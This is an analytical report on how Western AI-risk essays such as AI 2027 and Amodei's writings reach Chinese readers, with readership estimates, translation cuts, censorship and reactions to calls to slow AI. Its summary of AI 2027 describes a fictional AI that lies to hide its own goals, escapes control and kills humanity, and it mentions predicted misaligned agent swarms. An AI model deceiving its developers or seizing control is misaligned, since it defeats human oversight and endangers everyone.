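Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, and several colleagues later helped translate the paper into English, so English readers could also read its discussion of Bostrom's ideas.

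Chinese writers had mentioned Western warnings before, usually more briefly. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security includes a short history of public concern, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. More recent work discusses specific proposals. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, compares four scientific responses to catastrophic risk. One is "scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's plan for systems that explain the world without acting in it, which Yang says is often considered too idealistic. Another is "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligence, whose logic Yang thinks is sound. The English abstract calls Bengio "Joshua", which could leave readers unsure whose proposal "scientist AI" is.

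### Should outsiders promote these ideas in China?

Supporters of translation argue that China is investing heavily in AI, and that a student or official who reads only Chinese cannot weigh an argument that exists only in English. Some add that safety arguments should appeal even to a government that wants to win an AI race, since an AI system its builders cannot control is of no use to them.

The best-known warning against haste is Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Todd, who co-founded the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours and had lived in China for almost a year, argued against translating the movement's materials into Chinese or promoting them widely there. He worried mainly about "lock-in", meaning that first impressions are hard to correct, and thought that a bad one in China might also lead to censorship.

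Todd's examples of what could go wrong included the first Chinese name for effective altruism (有效利他主义), which suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign, and resembled the name of a political ideology. Another was 生存危机, a possible translation of "existential risk" that differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie video game *Resident Evil*. Todd recommended talking to a small number of experts in person first, and writing for the public only after a community of about 100 people had tested the material. Even then, he preferred books and podcasts to short articles. A guide published the same year, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018), encouraged people to become specialists on China instead.

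David Moss replied that most of Todd's arguments were about mass publicity. He argued that a small reading group needs texts in its own language, and that a faithful translation may distort the ideas less than new material. But Moss accepted that the difficulty of translating was a strong argument in China's case. Todd answered that in practice people who translate texts also share them widely.

Experience in the German-speaking countries gave some support to Todd's side. A member of the movement there reported that two introductory books had come out in German while most advanced material stayed in English. Years later, journalists still thought effective altruism was about donating to charity, and they often quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide. Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd about starting with personal contacts.

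All of this was about a moral movement, and it applies only partly to AI safety. A reader can accept Russell's account of why machines might resist being switched off without adopting any view about charity. Books like Russell's are also long, careful and aimed at a limited audience, which is close to what Todd recommended. In 2022 Todd said that the warning still held for countries like China, but that he should have stressed the importance of expanding into new languages by first building a capable local team and then investing heavily. gpcn similarly welcomed more translations but advised against broad outreach that oversimplifies.

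### The 2023 assessment and the replies

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Chinese contributor to LessWrong, an American web forum that has long discussed AI risk, wrote that they could see no AI safety field in China after more than five years of field-building. The writer had looked through China's forums on effective altruism, rationality and AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad. Most of the posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. By this account, Concordia was the only significant safety organisation and worked only on recruiting people to the field, while a single group, funded by its founder, did technical alignment research.

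The writer gave a cultural explanation. Colleagues found AI risk interesting and said they might work on it if someone paid well, but then went back to their tasks. The altruism put people off because they thought it was naive to want to change the world. The writer therefore wanted advocates to separate AI safety from effective altruism and to offer jobs to the many researchers whom Chinese companies had recently laid off.

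Several readers objected to the post, and one complained that it made empirical claims with almost no evidence. A Chinese reader who had left the country in 2015 reported knowing many young people there who did want to do good. The same reader said their interview about AI safety with the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The post's writer had also begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a favourite recruiting text in the West, but someone pointed out that a Chinese translation already existed and had pretty good reviews. However, a former master's student in data science at Tsinghua remembered no mention of AI safety there in 2020, and the self-funded alignment group confirmed that it was short of money.

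The assessment was probably right about the forums, but they were a poor place to look for Chinese interest in the subject. Huang and Gao had published in an engineering journal two years earlier, and CITIC sold its books to the general public. Anyone looking for a community organised like the Western one would miss both the article and the books.

It has also dated quickly. By 2024 Chinese researchers were producing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, and 11 research groups produced a substantial share of them. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* now names the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Peking University alignment laboratory among those publishing work on frontier systems and the risks of AGI, often with ideas close to those of Western safety organisations. Translation may have contributed, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces what it calls "a surprising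 convergence" between Chinese and Western views of frontier risk to developments inside China and Britain.

80,000 Hours still lists advising on translation and publication among its promising careers, but warns that one person acting alone could do lasting damage. People outside China no longer control how quickly this writing is translated. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese technology media summarise and translate new Western essays "even without deliberate outreach". A well-known text is therefore likely to reach Chinese readers within days, whether or not anyone has tested the wording on readers first.

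## How many people read the essays

Two studies have tried to measure how much attention these texts get in China. In April 2025, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributors jeanne_ and eeeee, examined the first Chinese reactions to a single forecast. The larger study, the AI Frontiers article of May 2026, covers four texts. Its author, Calvin Duff, is a British diplomat on sabbatical who learned to read standard written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. He did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

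The two studies seem to contradict each other on *AI 2027*, the only text they both cover. The first found low engagement almost everywhere, while Duff estimated that over a million people had read about it.

### The four essays

The four texts differ a good deal in form and in what they propose.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecasts AI progress by extending existing trends. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. The computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms each grow about threefold a year, which together gives roughly a tenfold annual gain. He also counts the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and expects another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. After that, hundreds of millions of AI systems could do AI research and fit a decade of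 progress on algorithms into a year or less. Much of the rest of the work concerns China. Aschenbrenner accuses American laboratories of practically handing their secrets to the Communist Party, and expects the US government to run its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state has a reason to sabotage a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate all the others. The state could hack the project or even attack its data centres, and a rival that expects this has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They also want governments to keep advanced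 chips away from terrorists and to make more chips at home, because so many now come from Taiwan.

*AI 2027* tells a story, with dates, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research. China, which is behind, steals its model. OpenBrain's AI develops goals of its own and lies about research that could expose them. When the staff find out, the company has to choose between racing on and slowing down. In the ending where it races on, the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed everywhere, and eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the ending where it slows down, researchers align a superintelligence, a small American committee controls it, and it makes a deal with a weaker Chinese AI that has escaped its makers' control.

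*The Adolescence of Technology* is a 20,000-word survey. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, which Axios explains as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work on their own without stopping. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that Amodei also predicts AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and calls for progressive taxes to spread the gains. Kahn thinks the remedies are more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had given before. He also considers the essay partly marketing, because Amodei repeatedly credits the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its models with reducing the risks.

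### Duff's figures

Duff's 61 sources all come from mainland China and are spread unevenly across the four essays.

| Essay | Published | Chinese articles | Estimated total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
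| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

The first two essays account for 19 of the 61 sources. If no source covers more than one essay, that leaves about 21 for each of the other two.

Duff takes the increase over time as a sign that more people in China are thinking about transformative AI. The "DeepSeek moment" of early 2025, when the Chinese company's R1 model drew worldwide attention, may be part of the reason. It can't be all of it, because *Superintelligence Strategy* came out after that and got the least coverage of the four. *AI 2027* came out a month later and got at least three times as much. Duff suggests that the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy*, deterrence between the United States and China, is more sensitive than the technology and less interesting to people who follow AI. *AI 2027* also has a plot and a timetable, which probably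 make it easier to turn into an article.

Some of the interest had little to do with safety. The 13 articles on *Situational Awareness* came in two waves, and the second, about a year after publication, followed news of the returns at Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. People who clicked on those later articles may have wanted investment ideas.

Financial media are prominent among the outlets too. Duff says Sina Finance, the investors' site Xueqiu, the *21st Century Business Herald* and the Chinese financial news provider Wall Street News gave extensive coverage to all four essays. "Extensive" must be a loose description for *Superintelligence Strategy*, since one article from each of those outlets and one from a state-backed think tank would make up five of the six articles about it. Duff thinks the best articles came from AI Era and Synced, the two AI-focused WeChat accounts. Organisations tied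 to the state published little, only the think tank's discussion and The Paper's coverage of two of the essays.

### Where the million comes from

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. That range is too wide to give a useful total, since twenty articles within it could have anywhere from 20,000 to 2 million views between them.

A total of over a million views depends on a few very popular pieces. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, where threads about *The Adolescence of Technology* had nearly 280,000 views, according to Duff. If these threads count as one source, two other pieces on the essay had 150,000 views each, and 18 more averaged a little over 23,000, the total would be about a million. Without the three largest, it would be about 420,000.

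Those numbers are invented, apart from the Zhihu figure, but they fit everything Duff reports, so the estimate is believable. It still depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the 18 smaller articles averaged 5,000 views, still well within the range, the total would be about 670,000.

The estimate for *Superintelligence Strategy* is the most sensitive to the views of a single article. Six articles would have to average more than 33,000 views to reach even 200,000 in total, so one popular article could easily account for most of its readers.

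### The first days of *AI 2027*

For the earlier study, jeanne_ and eeeee searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, then used the AI research tool Deep Research to find anything they had missed. They focused on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first few days after *AI 2027* came out, and analysed nine items: an AI Era article, a Zhihu thread, two videos on Bilibili, and five blog posts.

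Most of the view counts that could be found were tiny. The two videos had 105 and 844 views. A blog post that retold the scenario briefly but faithfully had 24 after almost two weeks. The only full Chinese translation found, credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had 105.

The Zhihu thread had 155,480 views, more than 99% of all the views the study reports, so "low engagement" is a fair description of the typical item but not of the total.

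The study also has no figures for what was probably the most widely read article. AI Era published a summary of *AI 2027* less than a day after the essay appeared, under a headline about superintelligence taking over the world in 2027 and humans becoming "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance and The Paper, which both have large audiences, republished the summary, but jeanne_ and eeeee could not find out how many people had read it on either site.

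The difference in dates also matters. The first study covers four days and notes that more coverage had appeared since. Duff, writing 13 months later, had more than twice as many items on *AI 2027*. On Zhihu, at least, most of the attention came early. Duff puts the views of threads about *AI 2027* at nearly 200,000, and the single thread in the first study had over three-quarters of that number within about two weeks.

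The two results are therefore compatible. Most Chinese items about *AI 2027* had few readers, and a handful had very many.

The number of articles also overstates how many people in China had studied the forecast for themselves. Several early items describe it as 76 pages long, when it has 71, and they tend to pick out the same milestones, so the writers were probably copying from one another or from AI Era. Many did link to the English original.

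### What a view count measures

A view means that someone opened a page. Zhihu's count doesn't show whether that person read a 3,000-word answer or left after the first line, and a headline about humans becoming NPCs will attract many people who leave quickly. Someone who returns to a thread may add to its count each time, and someone who sees the AI Era article on both WeChat and Sina Finance counts as two views. A million views therefore means fewer than a million readers, and perhaps far fewer who finished an article.

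The figures for Chinese articles also miss some readers. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and the figures don't include people who read them in English or people who see a screenshot or summary that a friend pasted into a group chat. These readers may be few, but they are likely to include some of the best informed.

A million is also a small number in China, which has more than a billion internet users. Even if every view came from a different person, only about one user in a thousand would have seen anything about *AI 2027*. The *Sanlian Life Week* interview on AI safety reportedly had more than 100,000 views, which would equal or exceed the count for all but six of Duff's sources. So these essays have reached a sizeable specialist audience but very little of the general public.

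None of the published figures include readers' occupations, so they don't show who the specialists are. Ten thousand views from engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba would matter more for AI safety than a million from people looking for share tips. Duff thinks the people who write for AI Era and Synced may influence officials and company staff, which is possible, but view counts can't confirm it. Accounts like Synced are aimed at people who follow AI closely, so their readers probably include a good number of engineers and researchers, along with students and investors.

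### Neutral articles and opinionated readers

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral. That is 52 sources, which leaves nine that took a position on the essays. Duff does not say how many of the nine agreed with the essays.

Duff calls the coverage "sympathetic", and the best evidence for this is the tone of some articles. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" and compared the power of AGI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. However, its article on *AI 2027* ended with critics who found the forecast unscientific or unrealistic, including the American AI researcher Ali Farhadi. It also cited Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity as an example of how extreme the team's views were. AI Era's editors seem to like dramatic stories about AI and to be willing to print both sides.

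The early blog posts were similarly mixed. A Weibo account affiliated with Peking University presented *AI 2027* as a serious projection and called for a wider debate about the future people want. A blogger on Tencent News called it scaremongering but worth reading. The scenario predicts that China will wake up to AI in mid-2026, and the blogger jokingly asked whether it hadn't already. A blogger called Liu Wei wrote the longest analysis, which contrasted the forecast with slower timelines from other forecasters. Liu thought it had overlooked limits on energy and data. Liu's site runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from inside China, so Liu may live abroad.

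Readers on Zhihu were blunter than most of the journalists. The thread that jeanne_ and eeeee examined had at least 36 answers, and many of them complained of bias against China. One commenter, who said that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants, asked why former OpenAI employees hated China. Some wanted Beijing to be tougher on the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". Two users dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy.

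Others disputed the forecast itself. A user called Hu Yiming accepted that AI might advance quickly, but saw the forecast as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. Hu questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment is, warned against developing AGI behind closed doors, and objected to its treatment of China, especially on chip controls. Another user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well, but still criticized it.

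Hu's answer is presumably the kind of response Western authors most want, because it judges the claims about speed and alignment separately, each on its merits. It also can't have been based on a typical Chinese summary, because many of these left out the rivalry with China. The commenters who complained about bias had probably read the English text, or at least heard about it from someone who had. Several also mentioned Hinton, Amodei and Aschenbrenner, so they had come across such ideas before *AI 2027*.

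These answers can't be taken to represent the whole audience. There were only 36 for 155,480 views, or about one for every 4,300, and people who feel insulted may be more likely to write than people who are quietly worried. The most alarmed comment in either study also comes from Zhihu, where a user quoted by Duff compared humanity to the passengers of a car about to go out of control, with those in the back "still discussing where to eat later". Duff's neutral label can describe a news summary reasonably well, but a thread with dozens of authors doesn't have a single position to classify.

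### The Sanders panel

Western arguments about AI also reach China through live events. On the evening of 29 April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The 75-minute event was livestreamed, and two of its four speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other two were Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

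Duff found that a high-profile Chinese commentary, which several websites republished, emphasised Sanders's fears about existential risk and the proposals for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. Duff sees the same pattern in the friendly coverage of Amodei's January essay, but gives no readership figure for the commentary.

In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, the two Chinese speakers had somewhat different worries. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. He added that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof. But he disagreed with Krueger's darker view of the future and thought superintelligence could become "super altruistic",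 particularly if people first learned to treat other animals better. Xue talked mostly about governance. He called international efforts fragmented, blamed this partly on geopolitics, and rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race.

A week later, Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published an English report titled *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It describes the four speakers as agreeing that uncontrollable AI is "not a distant science-fiction scenario" and that governments have done too little about it, but does not mention Zeng's disagreement with Krueger. The report is better evidence of the message the institute wanted foreigners to hear than of what people in China read about the event.

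The reaction in the United States was more hostile. Pekingnology quotes Fox News on the scrutiny Sanders faced for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. It also quotes a *Washington Post* editorial whose headline called his plan for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

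Chinese editors could cover Sanders more easily than Amodei. The panel included two respected Chinese scholars, and Sanders wanted Washington to work with Beijing, so editors could report the warnings about extinction in full without repeating any criticism of China. This may explain the friendly commentary as much as any interest in existential risk does.

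## What Chinese versions leave out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the 61 Chinese sources that Duff collected for AI Frontiers mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The omissions range from a single changed word to more than two hours of an interview.

### From a vague word to a missing chapter

A translation by a Chinese headhunting firm replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities", so a reader could think its warning about states refers to the US government. A summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* by the outlet 硅星GenAI discussed in general terms "misuse for seizing power", Amodei's heading for the part of the essay about autocracies. It left out his main example, the Chinese government.

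AI Era's editors cut the China storyline from *AI 2027*. Their timeline, which jeanne_ and eeeee translated word for word, begins in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI. It ends in December 2027, when an AI system called Agent-5 is consolidating power and humans have only a few months left to control their own future. It leaves out the theft of OpenBrain's model, OpenBrain's fictional Chinese competitor DeepCent, and the mid-2026 entry in which China wakes up to AI. Sina Finance and The Paper republished the article with the same cuts.

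Wall Street News made a much smaller, more targeted cut. It published a near-complete translation of Amodei's January essay without the paragraph that singles out the Party. In the original, Amodei lists "in order of severity" four groups that might use AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He then lists democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Duff reports that the rest of the essay remained intact. If that is exactly right, democracies top the list in the Chinese version, which also keeps Amodei's demand that nobody sell chips to the Party but lacks the main passage explaining why.

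The longest cut was to a podcast. A user of the video site Bilibili posted a Chinese-subtitled, 46-minute excerpt of Dwarkesh Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*. The excerpt stops after the fourth section, a debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Later sections, including "Race with China" and "Misalignment", never appeared on the account. Unlike the other cuts, this one removed much of the safety argument along with the politics.

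jeanne_ and eeeee suspect an editorial preference for avoiding questions of control and power. There may be a duller explanation. The uploader kept the first four sections in order and then stopped, as someone might who was tired of writing subtitles.

### Versions that kept China in

Liu Wei, whose blog post was the longest early analysis of *AI 2027*, kept nearly all the sensitive material but called China 东大, roughly "the big one in the East". Using that nickname, Liu described Chinese spies stealing an American model, China failing to catch up, and a Chinese AI betraying its makers in secret negotiations with American systems. Coded language and slang are common on the Chinese internet, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that decoding them often takes deep cultural familiarity. Software first scans for potentially sensitive posts, and human reviewers judge the ambiguous ones. A nickname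 might get past the software, but probably not past a Chinese reviewer. Liu may live abroad in any case. Liu's version also leaves out the ending in which people slow down and keep some control, so disaster looks inevitable.

On the developers' site Juejin, another blogger called the forecast "a science fiction article" and covered the race, the stolen model and even Taiwan. jeanne_ and eeeee think the label let the blogger do this without repercussions. The post also had only 24 readers, which may have helped as much.

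Some versions kept part of the politics. One Bilibili presenter covered most of the early scenes involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government in one of the endings. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈* (宝玉, February 2026), a WeChat summary of a podcast interview with Amodei, listed among its main questions whether China and the United States could each have their own "country of geniuses". According to WeChat's location label, 宝玉 posted it from the United States.

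The Zhihu threads are the only known place where many people in mainland China have seen open argument about how the essays treat their country.

### Who does the cutting, and why

US-China competition came up in 60% of the articles on *AI 2027* and 18% of those on *The Adolescence of Technology*. With around 21 articles on each essay, that is about 13 and 4 articles. About nine of the 19 articles on the other two essays also mentioned it. China is part of the story in *AI 2027*, so it is hard to leave out. Most of the criticism of China in Amodei's essay is in one section, which is easy to skip. That criticism is also harsher than anything in *AI 2027*, because it accuses the Party directly.

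Any short article about a 20,000-word essay leaves out most of it, and these percentages have no baseline because nobody has counted how often American or European summaries mention China. One reader of the *AI 2027* study asked for that comparison. Another had written a column on the forecast for *Business Weekly*, a Taiwanese magazine that mainland censors don't control. The column's English version never names China as America's rival in the race or mentions the stolen model, though it does warn that alignment could fail if "governments and companies" race to outpace their competitors. This is one short column, but it suggests that some of the missing 57% would be missing even without mainland censorship.

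Lack of interest, which Duff also suspects, is therefore a reasonable explanation for some short summaries. But the Zhihu commenters had plenty to say about China. Lack of interest also can't explain why a firm would replace "CCP" with a longer and vaguer phrase, or why a financial news service would translate nearly all of a long essay but drop the paragraph about the Party.

Those two cases look like caution. jeanne_ and eeeee attribute the sanitised posts mainly to self-censorship by authors who fear losing their accounts or worse. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who broke off a sentence about communism, is a rare case of an author admitting it in print. Zhang found the post still online five days later, after state-owned Yicai and other outlets had covered it sympathetically. Liu may have judged correctly how much he could say, or he may have been able to say more. Self-censorship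 works partly because writers can't easily find out which is true.

Editorial policy is hard to tell apart from self-censorship because the reader sees the same text either way. If a passage attacking the Party is missing from a Wall Street News translation, an editor may have a rule against printing such attacks, or the translator may have dropped the passage before any editor saw it. The difference matters mainly for how far a cut spreads. A blogger's caution affects one post, while cuts by AI Era's editors carry over to Sina Finance and The Paper when they republish its articles.

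The state does instruct the media, and the Party's Central Propaganda Department has historically taken the lead in "guiding" and restricting coverage, according to China Media Project. But neither study found an instruction about these essays. The coverage is also too uneven to suggest one, since an order not to mention the US-China race would not normally leave 26 sources mentioning it.

The originals also stayed accessible in China. *AI 2027* opens without a VPN, software for getting around the national firewall, even though it describes a possible coup against the Party's leaders. Readers of the first study doubted that this proves much. One explained that the firewall uses a blacklist, that even popular new sites can take months to be added, and that *AI 2027* is probably too obscure to ever be listed. Another guessed that the censors hadn't seen it.

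Both objections were strong in April 2025, days after the essay was published. They had weakened by May 2026, when the essay was still accessible and Chinese articles about it had passed an estimated million views. But a site in English reaches few people in China, and the authorities could tolerate it while forbidding the same words in Chinese. The open website is therefore evidence against a general ban on the subject, but weak evidence of what Chinese editors may print. The best explanation for the clearest cases is that authors and editors made the cuts themselves, knowing roughly what the state punishes.

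### What the argument loses

Readers of a version that leaves out the race between states learn that people may lose control of AI, but not why nobody stops building it. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese rival is close behind OpenBrain, which gives its managers a reason to continue even after they learn that their system has lied to them. In AI Era's timeline, the systems just keep getting more powerful, so the people building them look merely reckless.

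Chinese versions of the January essay omit a different step in the argument. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement may let the leader extend its lead until nobody can catch up, and that an authoritarian country must not reach that point first. This gives democracies a reason to hurry as well as to withhold chips. Chinese readers who never see this argument find Amodei calling his own product dangerous while continuing to build it, and may well conclude that he is a hypocrite or a salesman.

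At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's case for export controls to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years and reads its research papers. Amodei reasons that AI may multiply national power, so democracies should do everything possible to stay ahead, including controlling exports. The attendee was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it. One conversation is weak evidence, and translation may not have been the problem, since the attendee travels widely and works closely with researchers. But if someone that well connected found the idea new, readers who depend on Chinese summaries are unlikely to know it better.

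Chinese readers do hear about competition between companies, which Liu Shengyu described very frankly. That competition explains why one laboratory won't stop alone, but a government can order all its companies to slow down. No one can give that order to two governments. A reader who knows only about commercial rivalry could reasonably think domestic regulation would be enough, and would not see why a treaty needs inspections.

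The Weibo account affiliated with Peking University did keep this step. Its post mentioned the US-China race and said briefly that geopolitical pressure makes it hard to slow down.

The cuts may also have made some readers more receptive to the argument. A commenter on the first study thought that the passages about stolen models make *AI 2027* sound like more "China bad" noise to Chinese readers, who then miss its broader point. AI Era's version omits those passages, so readers can consider the claims about AI without resenting how China is portrayed.

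### Reading censorship as a signal

jeanne_ and eeeee propose using these patterns to judge how seriously Beijing takes AGI. Outsiders can't attend the leadership's meetings, but they can check which pages open in China and what Chinese articles omit. If the leadership came to regard AGI as a critical matter of national security, the two authors would expect three changes:

- censors would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a geopolitical contest;
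- the authorities would control discussion of AI inside China more tightly, and acceptable accounts of it would become more uniform;
- official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions would appear.

If texts like *AI 2027* went on circulating fairly freely, that might mean that competition over AGI was not yet a priority.

There is no sign of the first change. All four essays were still accessible in May 2026, and Chinese media have since carried warnings at least as stark. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report, republished by Guangming Online on 10 September, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Four days later, in *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), roughly "Amodei's finger snap", the business account Jinduan described in detail Amodei's case for slowing down, including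 the estimate that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet.

The evidence on the second change is mixed. The CAC has run several campaigns against gloomy content. *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Shijie Wang, 2025) describes one that treats online frustration over youth unemployment, gender conflict and social anxiety as a threat to national security. Egypt Independent lists "spreading fear and anxiety" among the targets of a CAC crackdown, and a forecast of human extinction could easily fall under that heading. But the known targets are mostly social issues. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports a February 2026 campaign that dealt with "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety" as well as the misuse of AI. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (Xinhua, 2026)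 describes a four-month campaign against disinformation and "digital swill" made with AI, not against writing about AI.

Censors protect the image of some AI products. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that they removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as an economic engine. Opinion still varies, though. In *China’s AI Jobs Problem* (2026), Farquharson contrasts confident commentary in state media with Chinese economists' warnings that AI could deepen the country's economic imbalances. A writer at Fudan University openly analyses Anthropic's commercial and political motives. In November, two months after state media attacked Amodei, the account Zimubang published *阿莫迪：AI领路人* (2026, roughly "Amodei: AI's guide"), a profile of more than 11,000 characters that credits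 him with twice leading AI out of the fog.

The third change, an increase in official messages, has certainly happened. In August 2025 the government published its AI+ plan, which calls for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But the plan is about using AI throughout the economy, which a government might want even if it didn't believe in superintelligence.

The replies to Amodei in September 2026 come closer to the prediction, and they included what Chinese versions usually omit. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in his essay and quoted his hope of widening America's lead. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), roughly "Brake or no brake, AI always has to involve China", from the Shanghai news site Guancha, explained the step that AI Era had left out. Amodei argues that China would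 gain an advantage if only the United States held back, so he wants strict verification of any agreement. Chinese editors can evidently print the race argument when they are rebutting it. The replies reveal little about Beijing's view of AGI, however, because it would probably answer a prominent American who wanted to restrict its access to chips whatever it thought of his forecasts.

The inference would be weak even with more evidence. Chinese media couldn't print a paragraph calling the Party a totalitarian threat, whatever the essay's subject, so its absence shows only that the Party dislikes criticism. A better test would be whether they are allowed to report on loss of control of AI when the source doesn't mention China. The Guangming Online article shows that so far they are.

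Free circulation is also ambiguous evidence of how seriously officials take AI risk. One commenter on the study argued that a clever censorship system would distinguish predicting a disaster from advocating one, and would leave *AI 2027* accessible because the Party needs to understand the danger. The commenter also noted that the leadership might be fully aware of AGI and keep its strategy off the public internet.

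Events in 2026 support part of this objection. By March Xi had told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to the New York Times, and in July he spoke publicly in Shanghai about loss of control. Chinese outlets kept printing foreign warnings even as top leaders grew more concerned, so the absence of censorship was not a sign that officials were indifferent to the risk.

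## Why calls to slow AI development are met with suspicion

Chinese outlets will print a foreign scientist's warning that AI could end humanity, but foreign proposals to slow AI down now get a much colder reception. The reaction was warmer in the spring of 2023, when Huang Tiejun was among the Chinese supporters of an open letter calling for a six-month pause. A report carried by Communications Today found that several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed the letter.

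The 2023 letter did not single out China, and a pause would have done little harm to Chinese companies because they had no model as good as GPT-4. By 2026 the best Chinese models were close to the American ones, and the people asking for restraint included the heads of companies that compete with Chinese developers.

Chinese commentators questioned Anthropic's motives in June 2026, both before and after it called for a slowdown. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributed the company's stance on China to its prices, which were reportedly dozens of times higher than DeepSeek's. Three days later, Anthropic released *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's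 *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

In late July, about a week after news of the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to help pace the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reported that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down and was betting on open-source models instead. There is little record of anyone in China replying to the letter directly. Its signatories were asking Washington to act, so Chinese officials and companies had no particular need to answer. They had more reason to in September, when Amodei used the letter's phrase and attached a policy on China to it.

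### The September episode

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. By "pacing" Amodei does not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
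2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

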